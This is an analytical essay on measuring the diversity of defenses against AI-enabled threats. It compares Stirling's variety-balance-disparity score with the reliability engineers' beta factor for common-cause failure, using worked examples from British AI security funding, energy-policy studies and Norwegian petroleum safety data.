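# Measuring the diversity of defenses against AI threats: variety, balance, disparity and the beta factor

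## Defenses as a portfolio and the problem of shared causes

Governments, foundations and companies pay for many separate measures against the harmful use of artificial intelligence. A *defense* is a measure that prevents, detects or limits one kind of harm. Like an investor who holds several stocks, a funder that pays for several defenses holds a portfolio and hopes its parts will fail at different times and for different reasons. Whether they do depends largely on whether the defenses share a *dependency*, which is something a defense needs in order to work, such as a cloud host, an AI model, a database or a source of funds. If a dozen defenses share one dependency and it fails, they can all stop working at the same time.

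Two methods, both first developed for problems other than AI threats, offer ways to check for this. Andy Stirling, who studies science and technology policy at the University of Sussex, developed a way to score the diversity of a portfolio, for uses such as energy supply and research funding. Reliability engineers in the nuclear, space, process and other industries estimate how often parts meant to back each other up fail together.

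### Three threats and six defenses

AI-assisted cyberattack is the use of AI to find weaknesses in computer systems, write malicious software or carry out a break-in. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes an attack in February 2026 in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services and reportedly got into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. The strongest models can do far more, at least in simulation. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report by AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced AI, describes tests in which two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled broke into a simulated network in every completed run, although the network had no deliberately planted way in. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major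 Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

One defense against such attacks is patching, where defenders find and repair flaws in their own code before an attack. Two pilots with highly capable AI models helped the British government find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Another is network monitoring, where staff and software watch traffic for signs of an intruder.

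Biological misuse means using AI to help design, make or spread a dangerous organism or toxin. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the research institute RAND, host Deanna Lee describes an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, but Lee treats the result as a warning. Companies that make DNA to order can check each requested sequence against known dangerous ones, a defense called DNA-synthesis screening. Public health agencies can test patients or sewage for unusual pathogens, a form of biological monitoring. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat screening as prevention and monitoring as detection.

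Deception at scale covers the fraud, impersonation and propaganda that AI makes easy to produce in bulk. GAO points to convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, and to deepfakes, fabricated recordings or images of real people. Detection software can flag synthetic audio and video. With provenance signatures, a camera or publisher attaches a record of where a file came from, in a form that shows any later tampering.

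### Why funders hold several defenses at once

No single defense is reliable enough. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) quantify what a funder gains by adding more. They discuss techniques for making AI systems safe, not defenses for society, but the same arithmetic applies. A single technique that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of one in a hundred. Ten less reliable techniques, each failing one time in ten, leave a risk of one in ten billion if harm requires all ten to fail and they fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the others fail. Engineers call this approach *defense in depth*.

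Diversity can also be justified without estimating probabilities. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analyzing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, values it partly as a hedge against ignorance and surprise. Someone who cannot list the ways things may go wrong, let alone estimate their odds, has good reason not to rely on one approach. AI threats fit that description fairly well. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, failed every attempt on the simulated network that both Astra models broke into every time. Sol's results would have been a poor guide to Astra's for a defender planning around them.

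Dung and Mai next suppose that the ten techniques always fail together. The risk is then one in ten, the same as if the funder had bought only one of them, and ten times the risk from the single good technique. Each technique's individual failure rate is the same in both cases, so a funder could not tell from the number of defenses, or from tests of each defense by itself, whether the true risk is nearer one in ten or one in ten billion.

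### Common-cause failure

Suppose a hospital has two backup generators that draw on one fuel tank. The second generator protects well against a worn starter motor in the first, but not against water in the tank, which stops both.

A *common-cause failure* occurs when two or more defenses, or two or more generators, fail from one shared cause. Rausand's lecture slides on reliability engineering, *Common Cause Failures*, split the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items failed. If water gets into a fuel tank that two generators share and both fail, the water is the root cause and the shared tank is the coupling factor. The two parts call for different repairs. A filter deals with the water, while a second tank deals with the coupling and would also help against a leak or a theft that nobody had thought to list.

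Failures with a shared cause need not happen at the same time. Rausand gives the example of several gas detectors in a room that becomes humid. The humidity makes every detector more likely to fail, but they may fail one by one with long gaps between, so an inspector who looked only for simultaneous failures would miss the pattern. In a cascade, one failure causes another rather than both having a shared cause, as when one generator stops and the other burns out under the doubled load.

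A large example of a shared cause came in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that AI models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and that on October 22 governments and companies around the world shut down sites to protect themselves. In Britain, 32 government services went offline for a time, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. The flaws were the root cause, and the common use of PHP was the coupling factor. The discovery was enough to make owners take their services offline, without a successful attack. These were public services, not defenses, but the operators of a defense that runs on PHP would have faced the same choice.

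Unlike generators that share a tank, defenses against AI threats face attackers who look for shared weaknesses. According to GAO, investigators found in June 2026 that attackers had set several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. A technique that gets past all of the products is a common cause of failure that attackers found deliberately. Records of accidental failures may therefore understate how often defenses will fail together when an attacker is trying to defeat them all.

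### Why different labels do not prove different dependencies

A label such as "DNA screening" or "network monitoring" describes what a defense does but gives little information about what it runs on. Two teams can buy tools from different vendors for different purposes and find out during an outage that both vendors rent the same AI model.

The British budget of October 2026 is a good test case because the government published the amounts and named some of the suppliers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces new money for four security programs, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that the delivered budget included all four. Two of them are AISI and a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The other two are the National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve the country's cyber defenses,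 and the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million in computing and model credits from OpenAI, up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support from Anthropic, and £100 million of government money. Up to two thirds of the lab's launch resources therefore come from two AI companies. HM Treasury names no supplier of AI models in its entries for the Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre, so the two programs may end up using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, other foreign models or British ones. According to LBC, OpenAI worked with the NCSC to contain the PHP flaws, but that doesn't establish a dependency on the company.

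One thing the four programs plainly do share is a paymaster. A later chancellor could cut all of them in a single spending round.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling argues that diversity in any field consists of three properties. *Variety* is the number of types of defense. *Balance* is how evenly the funder divides the portfolio among the types. *Disparity* is how different the types are from one another.

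Balance needs a number for each defense, its *share*: the amount that goes to that defense divided by the total for the whole portfolio, so that all the shares add up to one. The amount can be money, staff or anything else a funder can count. With the new British money as the amount, and each program standing in for a defense, the shares are:

| Program | New money | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | 0.40 |
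| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 0.29 |
| NERV Centre | £70 million | 0.17 |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | 0.14 |

By this count the variety is four, and the balance is moderate. But HM Treasury also splits the biosecurity line into £100 million for the lab and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures. Counting these as separate types raises the variety to five and lowers the largest share from 0.40 to 0.29, even though the spending is unchanged. A count of programs also doesn't show what the portfolio leaves out, such as deception, which is not the stated target of any of the four entries.

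Disparity is how much the items in a portfolio differ from one another, and considering it guards against mistaking many similar defenses for a diverse set. Stirling compares a community of twenty kinds of beetle with one that has fewer than twenty species, drawn from different groups of insects, reptiles and mammals. The beetle community has more variety, but Stirling judges the mixed community more diverse because its members differ far more from one another. Similarly, a funder with twenty phishing filters has high variety but low disparity. Measuring disparity requires someone to decide which differences count, and Stirling acknowledges that two assessors with different views of what matters can reach different disparities for the same portfolio without either making a mistake.

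### Composition and failure

Stirling's diversity score combines variety, balance and disparity. It depends only on what the portfolio contains and in what proportions, so a funder can calculate it before anything has gone wrong. If the funder replaced every defense with a useless imitation of the same type and price, the score would stay the same even though every defense would fail.

Estimating failure requires other information: how often each defense fails, from what causes and over what period. The *beta factor* (β), unrelated to beta in finance, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other components. A beta factor of 0.1 means that one in ten of a component's failures is a common-cause failure. Unlike the diversity score, the beta factor does not depend on how a funder divides its money.

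The two should arguably move together. Rausand tells engineers that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, and his typical examples include the same design, software, procedures, operating staff and location. If similarities make defenses fail together, a portfolio of dissimilar defenses should have fewer shared failures.

The argument holds only if the assessor compares the right features. Suppose the hospital replaces one of its generators with one of a different make and design, maintained by a different contractor. An assessor who compares those features will call the pair disparate, but water in the tank they share will still stop both. If the hospital instead keeps two identical generators and gives each its own tank, the same assessor will give the pair a lower diversity score, even though it is less exposed to bad fuel, because water in one tank stops only one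 generator. A design flaw could still stop both identical generators.

A funder with a high diversity score therefore cannot yet conclude that its other defenses will hold when one fails. It first has to know when a high score means that the defenses are unlikely to fail together.

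## Stirling's case for scoring variety, balance and disparity

Stirling designed his score for decisions that past records cannot guide, not for predicting joint failures. An investor can use years of prices to see how two stocks move together, and finance theory bases its measures of diversification on such records. Even there, Stirling calls some of the necessary assumptions "heroic". A planner choosing power stations that will run for decades has no comparable record of wars, inventions and changes in the law.

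The planner can still tell that a wind farm and a gas plant are less alike than two gas plants. Stirling would spread effort over unlike options, so that a surprise that ruins one is likely to leave another working. This assumes that a surprise tends to affect similar options in similar ways. He also wants diversity because a mix of approaches stimulates innovation, guards against lock-in (where an early choice becomes too hard to reverse) and lets people with opposed values each find something they support. A funder might want diversity for those reasons even if it did nothing to reduce the risk of failure.

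Deliberate diversification means choosing some options that the planner expects to perform worse, and it can mean losing economies of scale, common standards and clear accountability. Stirling also observes that the word "diversity" sounds appealing, which makes it useful to advocates of weak options.

### What counts and concentration indices leave out

Stirling compares an electricity system that draws equally on lignite, brown coal, oil and gas with one that draws equally on coal, nuclear power and renewables. He judges the second more diverse, which seems right because lignite and brown coal are much the same fuel. Yet a simple count of energy sources favors the first system by four to three. So does the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which American competition regulators use to measure market concentration. The index adds up the squares of the shares, so a lower figure means less concentration,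 and the first system scores 0.25 against 0.33 for the second.

Adding distances to the calculation solves that problem but creates another, because people disagree about distances and about how much evenness should matter compared with number. Stirling doubts that any formula could combine the three properties in a way that everyone would have to accept, so he calls his score a heuristic rather than a definitive index, which would offer one number as the measure of a system's diversity. An analyst using the heuristic runs the same formula under each viewpoint in turn and checks which conclusions still hold. A government that published one diversity score for its defenses, without the ratings behind it, would be using the formula in the way he advises against.

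### From ratings to a score

The first step is to rate each option on some attributes. The ratings below (1 for yes, 0 for no) are invented, and the four attributes stand in for whatever an assessor thinks is important. Choosing good attributes for AI defenses is a separate problem.

| Attribute | Patching | Network monitoring | DNA-synthesis screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an AI model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
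| Government staff run it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs computer-security specialists | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Checks against a list of known dangers | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Stirling treats each option as a point in a space with one dimension for every attribute, and measures the disparity between two options as the straight-line distance between their points. The assessor squares the difference on each attribute, adds the squares and takes the square root, then divides by the largest possible distance, which is 2 for four yes-or-no attributes, to put the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Patching and monitoring differ on one attribute, so their distance is 0.5. Monitoring and screening differ on three, which gives 0.87, and patching and screening differ on all four, which gives 1.

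Attributes can have more than two possible values, and some can count more than others. Using made-up data, Stirling rates 29 options for British electricity on 20 attributes. He gives the most weight to whether generation is centralized, and half as much to whether the option burns fossil fuel.

The second step brings in the shares. Suppose the funder gives 0.5 of the budget to patching, 0.3 to monitoring and 0.2 to screening. For each pair, the assessor multiplies the distance by both shares:

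| Pair | Distance × share × share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Patching and monitoring | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Patching and screening | 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.100 |
| Monitoring and screening | 0.87 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.052 |

The diversity score D is the sum, 0.227. In symbols, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between defenses i and j, pᵢ and pⱼ are their shares, and the sum counts each pair once:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

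A pair of defenses adds a lot to D only if the two are far apart and both have substantial funding. D is 0.25 for two equally funded defenses with nothing in common and 0.33 for three, and it stays below 0.5 however many the funder adds. The invented portfolio therefore scores about two thirds of the maximum for three defenses.

Doubling D gives Q, which is 0.454 here and easier to interpret. Q is the average distance between the defenses funded by two pounds picked at random from the budget, with the first put back before the second is picked. D is doubled because the picks can produce any given pair in either order. The statistician C. R. Rao derived Q in 1982, and ecologists know it as Rao's quadratic entropy. Stirling learned of Rao's work from a colleague, Ismael Rafols, only after the journal had accepted his paper, and he credits it in a note as an early and rigorous derivation from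 somewhat different criteria. Many later authors use the name "Rao-Stirling diversity" and count each pair twice. If the distances run from 0 to 1, any published score of 0.5 or more must be Q rather than D.

### The ten criteria

Stirling justifies the formula by listing ten things that a good measure of diversity should do. Two of them are to give a score of zero when there is only one type of option, and when all the options are effectively identical. Three more are to give a higher score as the number of types rises, if they have equal shares and are equally different; as the shares become more even, if variety and disparity stay fixed; and as the distances between types grow, if variety and balance stay fixed.

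The formula should also accept any view of which differences matter. For a given view, the score should not depend on how the assessor sorts the options into categories. Suppose the funder splits the patching budget between two identical teams and lists them separately. The distance between the teams is zero, so that pair adds nothing to D. Each team contributes half of what patching contributed before, so D is still 0.227.

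Under the remaining criteria, the formula should be as simple as possible, let users set the weight on each property openly, and combine easily with other concerns such as cost. Stirling writes that D meets the first seven criteria and that its simplicity is a matter of judgment. The formula needs additions to meet the last two.

### Changing the exponents

To let users change the weights, Stirling adds an exponent a to the distances and an exponent b to the shares:

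Δ = Σ (dᵢⱼ)ᵃ (pᵢ pⱼ)ᵇ

Any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so setting an exponent to 0 takes that ingredient out of the calculation. Setting each to 0 or 1 gives four variants:

| a | b | What remains | Property | Value for the invented portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The number of pairs | Variety | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | The sum of pᵢ pⱼ | Balance | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | The sum of the distances | Disparity | 2.37 |
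| 1 | 1 | D | Diversity | 0.227 |

The property labels are imprecise. The balance variant also depends on variety, so two equally funded defenses score 0.25 and ten score 0.45, although both portfolios are perfectly even. Stirling describes the variant in his table as "balance-weighted variety".

The choice of exponents can reverse a ranking. Stirling imagines an energy portfolio that gets 90 percent of its supply from one of three very different sources, and suggests that it might reasonably count as less diverse than an even mix of three sources that are more alike. As an invented example, suppose the two minor sources in the first portfolio supply 5 percent each, and the distance between any two sources is 1 in the first portfolio and 0.3 in the even mix. With both exponents at 1, the even mix scores slightly higher, 0.10 to 0.09. With b at 0, the shares no longer affect the score, and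 the first portfolio scores higher, 3 to 0.9. Someone who cares whether an option exists at all, perhaps because a small program can grow quickly in an emergency, has a reason to prefer a low b.

### Weighing diversity against performance

Because D ignores how well each defense works, Stirling puts diversity into a larger equation, in which the value of a portfolio is the performance of its parts plus a bonus for diversity. With both exponents at 1, it reads:

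V = Σ pᵢ sᵢ + δ Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ ιᵢⱼ

Here sᵢ is the performance of option i, a sum of the assessor's scores for it on criteria such as cost and reliability, each weighted by the criterion's importance. The diversity weight δ sets how much performance the assessor would give up for more diversity. The interaction term ιᵢⱼ is normally 1, but it is slightly higher for pairs of options that work well together and slightly lower for pairs that interfere with each other.

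Suppose a portfolio can include only patching and network monitoring, with invented performance scores of 0.8 and 0.5, the same distance of 0.5 as before and no interaction. The best portfolio is all patching until δ passes 0.6. It is 80 percent patching at a δ of 1, 65 percent at 2 and 55 percent at 6. The shares approach an even split as δ grows but never reach it. The diversity bonus also lowers average performance, which falls from 0.8 to about 0.7 at a δ of 2.

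No formula gives the right value of δ. Stirling interprets a low δ as confidence in the performance scores, and a high δ as doubt about them or a desire for the other benefits of diversity. He suggests calculating the best portfolio at every value of δ and showing the whole range, so that people can see which options are included only when δ is high.

The interaction term has limited use for capturing shared failures because it multiplies the distance between options. That distance is zero for two identical options, so the term has no effect however badly they interact, even though identical options are the most likely to share a weakness.

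### What nine energy experts did with the method

Yoshizawa, Stirling and Suzuki (2009) reported the first real trial in *Electricity System Diversity in the UK and Japan*. In late 2007 they interviewed four British and five Japanese specialists anonymously, for one to three hours each. The group included academics, heads of research institutes, a utility executive, a former industry executive who advised the British government, and a councillor in a Japanese ministry. Each chose criteria for judging ways to generate electricity, gave every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each criterion, and weighted the criteria. Software then calculated the best portfolio for increasing weights on diversity.

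Yoshizawa and colleagues derived the distances between options from the experts' performance scores rather than asking for separate ratings of disparity. Two options were far apart if their performance came from different criteria, such as low cost for one and low emissions for the other. The calculation first removed the overall level of performance, so a good option and a bad one with the same mix of strengths counted as alike. The experts could have added other attributes but seldom did. Using the performance scores saved time in a demanding interview, but it could place a wave plant and a solar plant far apart because their strengths differed, even if both relied on the same grid connection.

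Five of the nine show how far apart the results were:

| Expert | Heaviest criteria | Best portfolio with little or no weight on diversity | As the diversity weight rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| British academic economist | Engineering cost (1,200), then climate and long-run security (600 each) | Mostly gas, and coal with carbon capture | Biomass, coal, nuclear and offshore wave power entered; wind and tidal stream eventually left |
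| British former industry executive | Climate and speed of implementation (100 each); cost got 20 | A large share of nuclear | Gas with carbon capture grew |
| British utility executive | Engineering cost and climate (19 each) | 95 percent nuclear, 5 percent fuel cells | Many options entered and nuclear shrank |
| Director of a private Japanese institute | Cost, environment and resource limits (50 each) | Renewables | Solar panels stayed dominant; wind left |
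| Japanese ministry councillor | Environment (90), then cost (70) | A broad mix | Little changed |

The councillor's portfolio barely moved because the councillor had capped every option, and the caps added up to almost exactly the whole supply, which left almost no room for the mix to change. The 95 percent nuclear share is at the other extreme. Yoshizawa and colleagues call it unrealistic and say that in a fuller study the executive would have gone back and added limits.

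Yoshizawa and colleagues compared all nine sets of portfolios statistically. The British and Japanese experts separated fairly clearly at every diversity weight tested, with the British leaning toward gas and wind and the Japanese toward coal, nuclear and hydro. On a second dimension, which roughly contrasted renewable with conventional sources, the experts moved closer together as the weight rose. Yoshizawa and colleagues take this as some support for the idea that diverse portfolios can reconcile people who disagree. But part of the convergence is arithmetic, because a high diversity weight outweighs the performance scores on which the experts disagreed. They rightly warn against reading much into any of these patterns, since they had only nine interviews.

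For all nine experts, wind, wave, solar and the other renewables were also at least as different from one another as coal, oil and gas were. An official table that lists coal, oil, gas, nuclear and "renewables" therefore groups these very varied sources together and understates how much diversity they add.

Two Japanese specialists in energy security asked why liquefied natural gas disappeared from their portfolios when they put more weight on diversity, and a third was surprised that gas never appeared. Yoshizawa and colleagues explain that the attributes of such an option lie between those of other options, so more extreme options provide the same contrasts more strongly. They say this happened because there were too few attributes, and expect that finer ratings would return gas to the portfolios.

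Their software used squared distances, which probably contributed, because squaring shrinks moderate differences relative to large ones. In the invented portfolio of patching, monitoring and screening, D is highest with plain distances at about 34 percent patching, 23 percent monitoring and 43 percent screening. With squared distances, the best split is half patching and half screening, with nothing for monitoring. Squaring the distances can therefore determine whether a defense receives any money, yet few readers of the final chart would notice that step.

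The input scores could matter as much. When Yoshizawa and colleagues used the British economist's pessimistic score for coal with carbon capture instead of the middle one, that option disappeared from every portfolio. Even so, they found that results typically differed more between experts than any one expert's results changed under such tests. That supports using the method to compare viewpoints, and counts against using one expert's ratings to find the best mix.

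### Later energy studies

Stirling (2010), in *Multicriteria diversity analysis*, sets out the method for energy policy in general. He complains that policy analysts tend to look at only some of the properties of diversity, which leaves room for ambiguity and special pleading. He also argues that energy diversity can help a country move to sustainable sources as well as secure its supply.

Shmelev and Van Den Bergh (2016) also weigh diversity against performance. *Optimal diversity of renewable energy alternatives under multiple criteria* adds social and environmental criteria to a model that finds the cheapest British energy mix. They argue that a mix that looks best on cost or carbon alone may be less attractive once its effects on land use and employment are included. They look for mixes that do acceptably well on every criterion rather than a single optimum.

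Some researchers still leave out disparity. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) generated 691 possible ways to supply Ruhr University Bochum with carbon-free energy. They interviewed 16 people, including managers, staff, students and outside experts, about what the system should achieve. The final list of objectives included energy diversity, which they measured with the Shannon index. This index multiplies each share by its natural logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. The British government used the same index in its 2008 energy indicators. Yoshizawa and colleagues criticized the index for covering only part of diversity and for being highly sensitive to how analysts draw the categories.

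The Shannon index is sensitive to how an analyst divides the options into categories. A supply that is half gas and half renewables has an index of 0.69. If the analyst lists the renewables as equal parts wind and solar, the index rises to 1.04, although the supply hasn't changed. If gas is treated as wholly unlike the renewables, Stirling's D starts at 0.25 and rises only in proportion to how different the assessor thinks wind and solar are, to at most 0.31.

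The Shannon index, however, requires no judgment about distances, which is attractive to analysts who already have eleven objectives to measure across hundreds of alternatives. Bergup and colleagues also measured exposure to swings in energy prices as a separate objective, so they captured one important shared risk directly. A funder who knows which shared risk to fear may do better to measure it directly than to rely on a general score.

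### Whether the score rewards balance

D does not meet all the criteria as Stirling words them. Suppose two of three defenses are identical and the third has nothing in common with either. If each gets a third of the budget, the identical pair adds nothing, the two pairs that include the third defense add 1/9 each, and D is 0.222. If the identical defenses get a quarter each and the third gets half, those two pairs add 1/8 each. D then rises to 0.25, even though the shares are less even and the number of defenses and the distances between them are unchanged.

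One reply is that two identical defenses are one type under two labels, so they should share one weight. The first portfolio would then have a two-to-one split between two types and the second an even split, so the second would deserve its higher score. Stirling's electricity data fit this reading. Some sources appear twice, such as "new wind 1" and "new wind 2", with identical ratings on every attribute and so a distance of zero between them.

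The reply is sound for exact duplicates, but it shows that two of the criteria conflict and no formula can satisfy both. The second portfolio must score higher if relabeling can't change the score and an even split between two distinct types is best, but the first must score higher if the score is always highest when every listed defense has the same share.

Merging does not help with near-duplicates. If the two similar defenses are 0.1 apart, they are no longer the same defense, but the uneven split still scores higher than equal thirds (0.256 against 0.233). A better repair is to require that the score rise with balance only when all the options are equally different. Stirling already attaches this condition to the criterion on variety, and D passes the revised test. For a funder worried about surprises, the uneven split is arguably wiser anyway, because it puts more money into the defense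 least like the others.

Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018), in *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals*, report that Ronald Rousseau, who studies similar measures, had also published a counterexample. Rousseau concluded that balance "simply is not present" in the score. That goes too far, since D depends on balance as it should when distances are equal. He also argued that balance is not essential to diversity.

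### Measuring the three properties separately

Loet Leydesdorff, who studies how to measure science, prefers to keep balance and change the formula. In *Diversity and interdisciplinarity* (2018), he points out that D uses only distances and shares, and doubts that two quantities can cover three properties. The product of the shares has to measure both variety and balance, so there is no way to tell which of them changed the score.

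He would measure each property on its own scale from 0 to 1, then multiply the results. In the version that Leydesdorff and colleagues settled on, variety is the number of types present divided by the number available. Balance is one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all the shares are equal and approaches 1 when one type has everything. Disparity is the plain average of the distances. The invented portfolio contains three of the six defenses introduced earlier, so its variety is 3/6, or 0.5. Its balance is 0.8 and its disparity is 0.79, which gives a product of 0.32. From the separate scores, a funder can see that the portfolio's weak point is the number of defenses it leaves out, which a D of 0.227 does not show.

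The evidence that Leydesdorff's measure works better than Rao-Stirling diversity is weak. He compared the patent portfolios of twenty cities. Rao-Stirling diversity put them all between 0.50 and 0.83, with Rotterdam level with Boston and ahead of Shanghai, which he found counterintuitive. His own measure spread the cities from 0.03 to 0.74 and put Shanghai first and Rotterdam sixteenth. But the first version of his measure multiplied by the Gini coefficient, so a city scored higher for having a less even portfolio. Leydesdorff and colleagues later corrected the formula, though the city ranking they cite in its favor matches the one from the uncorrected version. That ranking also had a rank correlation of 0.997 with variety, so simply counting patent classes would have produced nearly the same list.

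Measuring variety, balance and disparity separately also brings back the problem of labels, as the example of two identical defenses and one unlike them shows. If the assessor lists all three separately, out of six available, Leydesdorff and colleagues' formula gives 0.33 for equal thirds and 0.28 for the uneven split. If the assessor merges the duplicates, leaving two types out of five, it gives 0.33 for equal thirds and 0.40 for the uneven split. This clerical choice reverses the ranking, whereas D is 0.222 for equal thirds and 0.25 for the uneven split either way.

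A more serious loss is that separate measures no longer show whether the money goes to similar or different defenses. Suppose the two identical defenses get 45 percent of the budget each and the different one gets 10 percent. If one of the duplicates swaps shares with the different defense, the list of shares and the list of distances stay the same, so the separate measures and their product, about 0.26, don't change. D rises from 0.09 to 0.25 because the duplicates' combined share of the budget falls from 90 to 55 percent. A funder who fears hidden duplication needs to see that difference. The separate figures are still worth printing next to D because they help explain why it changed.

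## The reliability engineers' case for estimating a beta factor

A reliability engineer would directly estimate the chance that defenses fail together, instead of scoring how different they are. Making defenses different is one way to reduce that chance, but how much it helps varies from case to case, and differences that don't reduce the chance of joint failure don't protect a funder.

Norwegian petroleum regulations, for example, require "sufficient independence" wherever a plant needs more than one safety barrier. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a study from the Norwegian research organization SINTEF, discusses when a mix of equipment helps to achieve this. No single measuring principle works well for the level of a fluid whose density and composition keep changing, so two kinds of level gauge can be worth having. Valves and pressure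 gauges behave more steadily, so mixing types helps less. Each extra type of device also leaves technicians less familiar with the others, which can cause mistakes.

Some remedies for common-cause failures don't make components more diverse. A sand filter protects two identical valves on the same pipe from erosion, and better training stops an operator from miscalibrating every gauge in the same way. Neither would change a diversity score based on the design of the valves and gauges.

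### Splitting failures into shared and independent parts

Suppose a funder pays for two deepfake detectors, each of which misses one fake in a hundred, so the failure probability p is 0.01. One in ten of each detector's misses has a cause that it shares with the other, such as the same gap in their training data, so β is 0.1. These numbers are invented.

The model splits each detector's probability of missing a fake, p, into a shared part, βp, and an independent part, (1 − β)p. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.009. Both detectors miss a fake if the shared cause occurs or if each fails for its own reasons, so the probability that both miss is about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.00108. Out of 100,000 fakes, about 108 would get past both detectors, compared with 10 if the detectors failed independently.

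For n identical components, the *all-fail rate*, which is the probability that every component in a group fails at once, is approximately:

all-fail rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as the funder adds detectors, but the first does not change:

| Detectors | Fakes that pass all of them, per 100,000, if independent | The same with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
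| 2 | 10 | 108 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100.07 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 100.001 |

Adding more detectors of the same kind cannot bring the total below 100. With two detectors, halving β to 0.05 lowers the total from 108 to 59, and halving each detector's own miss rate instead lowers it to 52. Adding a third detector would lower the total by only 8.

Rausand has engineers enter each shared cause they know of as a separate item in the calculation. For two pressure sensors, he lists a blocked pipe connection that serves both and a calibration error that affects both. The beta factor covers the remaining shared causes, which would be unmanageable to list one by one.

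Hauge and colleagues describe a fire during which several emergency valves closed too slowly. The valves all drew power from one hydraulic unit, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. The incident at first looked like a typical common-cause failure, but they write that the hydraulic unit would ideally have been a separate item in the calculation. By the same logic, a funder that knows two defenses run on one AI model should give that model its own failure probability and use β only for shared causes the funder has not identified.

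### Beta factors from failure records

The most direct way to estimate β is to count failures. Norwegian operators had long relied on expert judgment and figures from the nuclear industry, so SINTEF collected data from the operators' own industry. Its researchers reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications, covering three to four years at six installations, in meetings of three to five days with staff who knew the equipment.

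They concentrated on dangerous failures that automatic checks had not detected, such as a valve that would not close when someone tested it. They counted failures as shared if similar components had failed from the same root cause and staff had found the failures in the same test or at the same time. The last column below gives the values in the industry's 2013 data handbook:

| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, in shared events | Suggested β | Handbook β |
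|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

Many of the shared causes were ordinary mistakes. Badly designed hydraulic connections made 19 shutdown valves close too slowly. Another 11 failed because they were the wrong type, which opens on losing power instead of closing. The plants had not recorded many of these events as common-cause failures, even when staff had reported the same fault several times. Shared causes could easily go unnoticed in routine incident reports from AI defenses too.

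For two components that each fail one time in a hundred, raising β from the old value of 5 percent to the new value of 12 percent more than doubles the rate at which both fail, from about 0.0006 to 0.0013.

The suggested values are much less certain than a single column of percentages implies. The 54 failures of level transmitters, which measure the level of liquid in a tank, show why. Of these, 41 were single failures, and the other 13 came from three shared events, which affected nine, two and two transmitters. Hauge and colleagues estimated β in three ways:

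- The share of failures that belonged to a shared event is 13 out of 54, or 24 percent.
- If each shared event counts as only two failures, the share is 6 out of 47, or 13 percent.
- The chance that, when one particular transmitter fails, another particular transmitter in its group fails with it comes to 18 percent. This assumes groups of nine, because the records did not show which transmitters belonged together.

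Nearly all of the last figure comes from the one event that affected nine transmitters. The researchers gave most weight to this kind of estimate but adjusted it by judgment. For fire dampers, the estimate was 37 percent, and they suggested 20. Results also varied between installations, from 5 to 40 percent for shutdown valves alone.

The conclusion that the handbook values were too low is better supported, because even the lowest of the three estimates is at least twice the handbook value for every type of equipment. But the estimates are higher than they would otherwise be because the researchers counted failures as shared even when the components belonged to separate safety systems, where a joint failure might do less harm.

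Few funders of AI defenses could estimate a beta factor from failure records this way. SINTEF had several years of records on 1,120 shutdown valves of broadly similar function, and these included 12 shared failures. A funder with six defenses, each unlike the others and often updated, might wait decades to see 12.

### Beta factors from checklists

When there are too few failures to estimate β from data, engineers estimate it by scoring the system's design and operation. R. A. Humphreys developed an early scoring method in 1987. It weighted eight factors by expert judgment and gave values of β from 0.01 to 30 percent.

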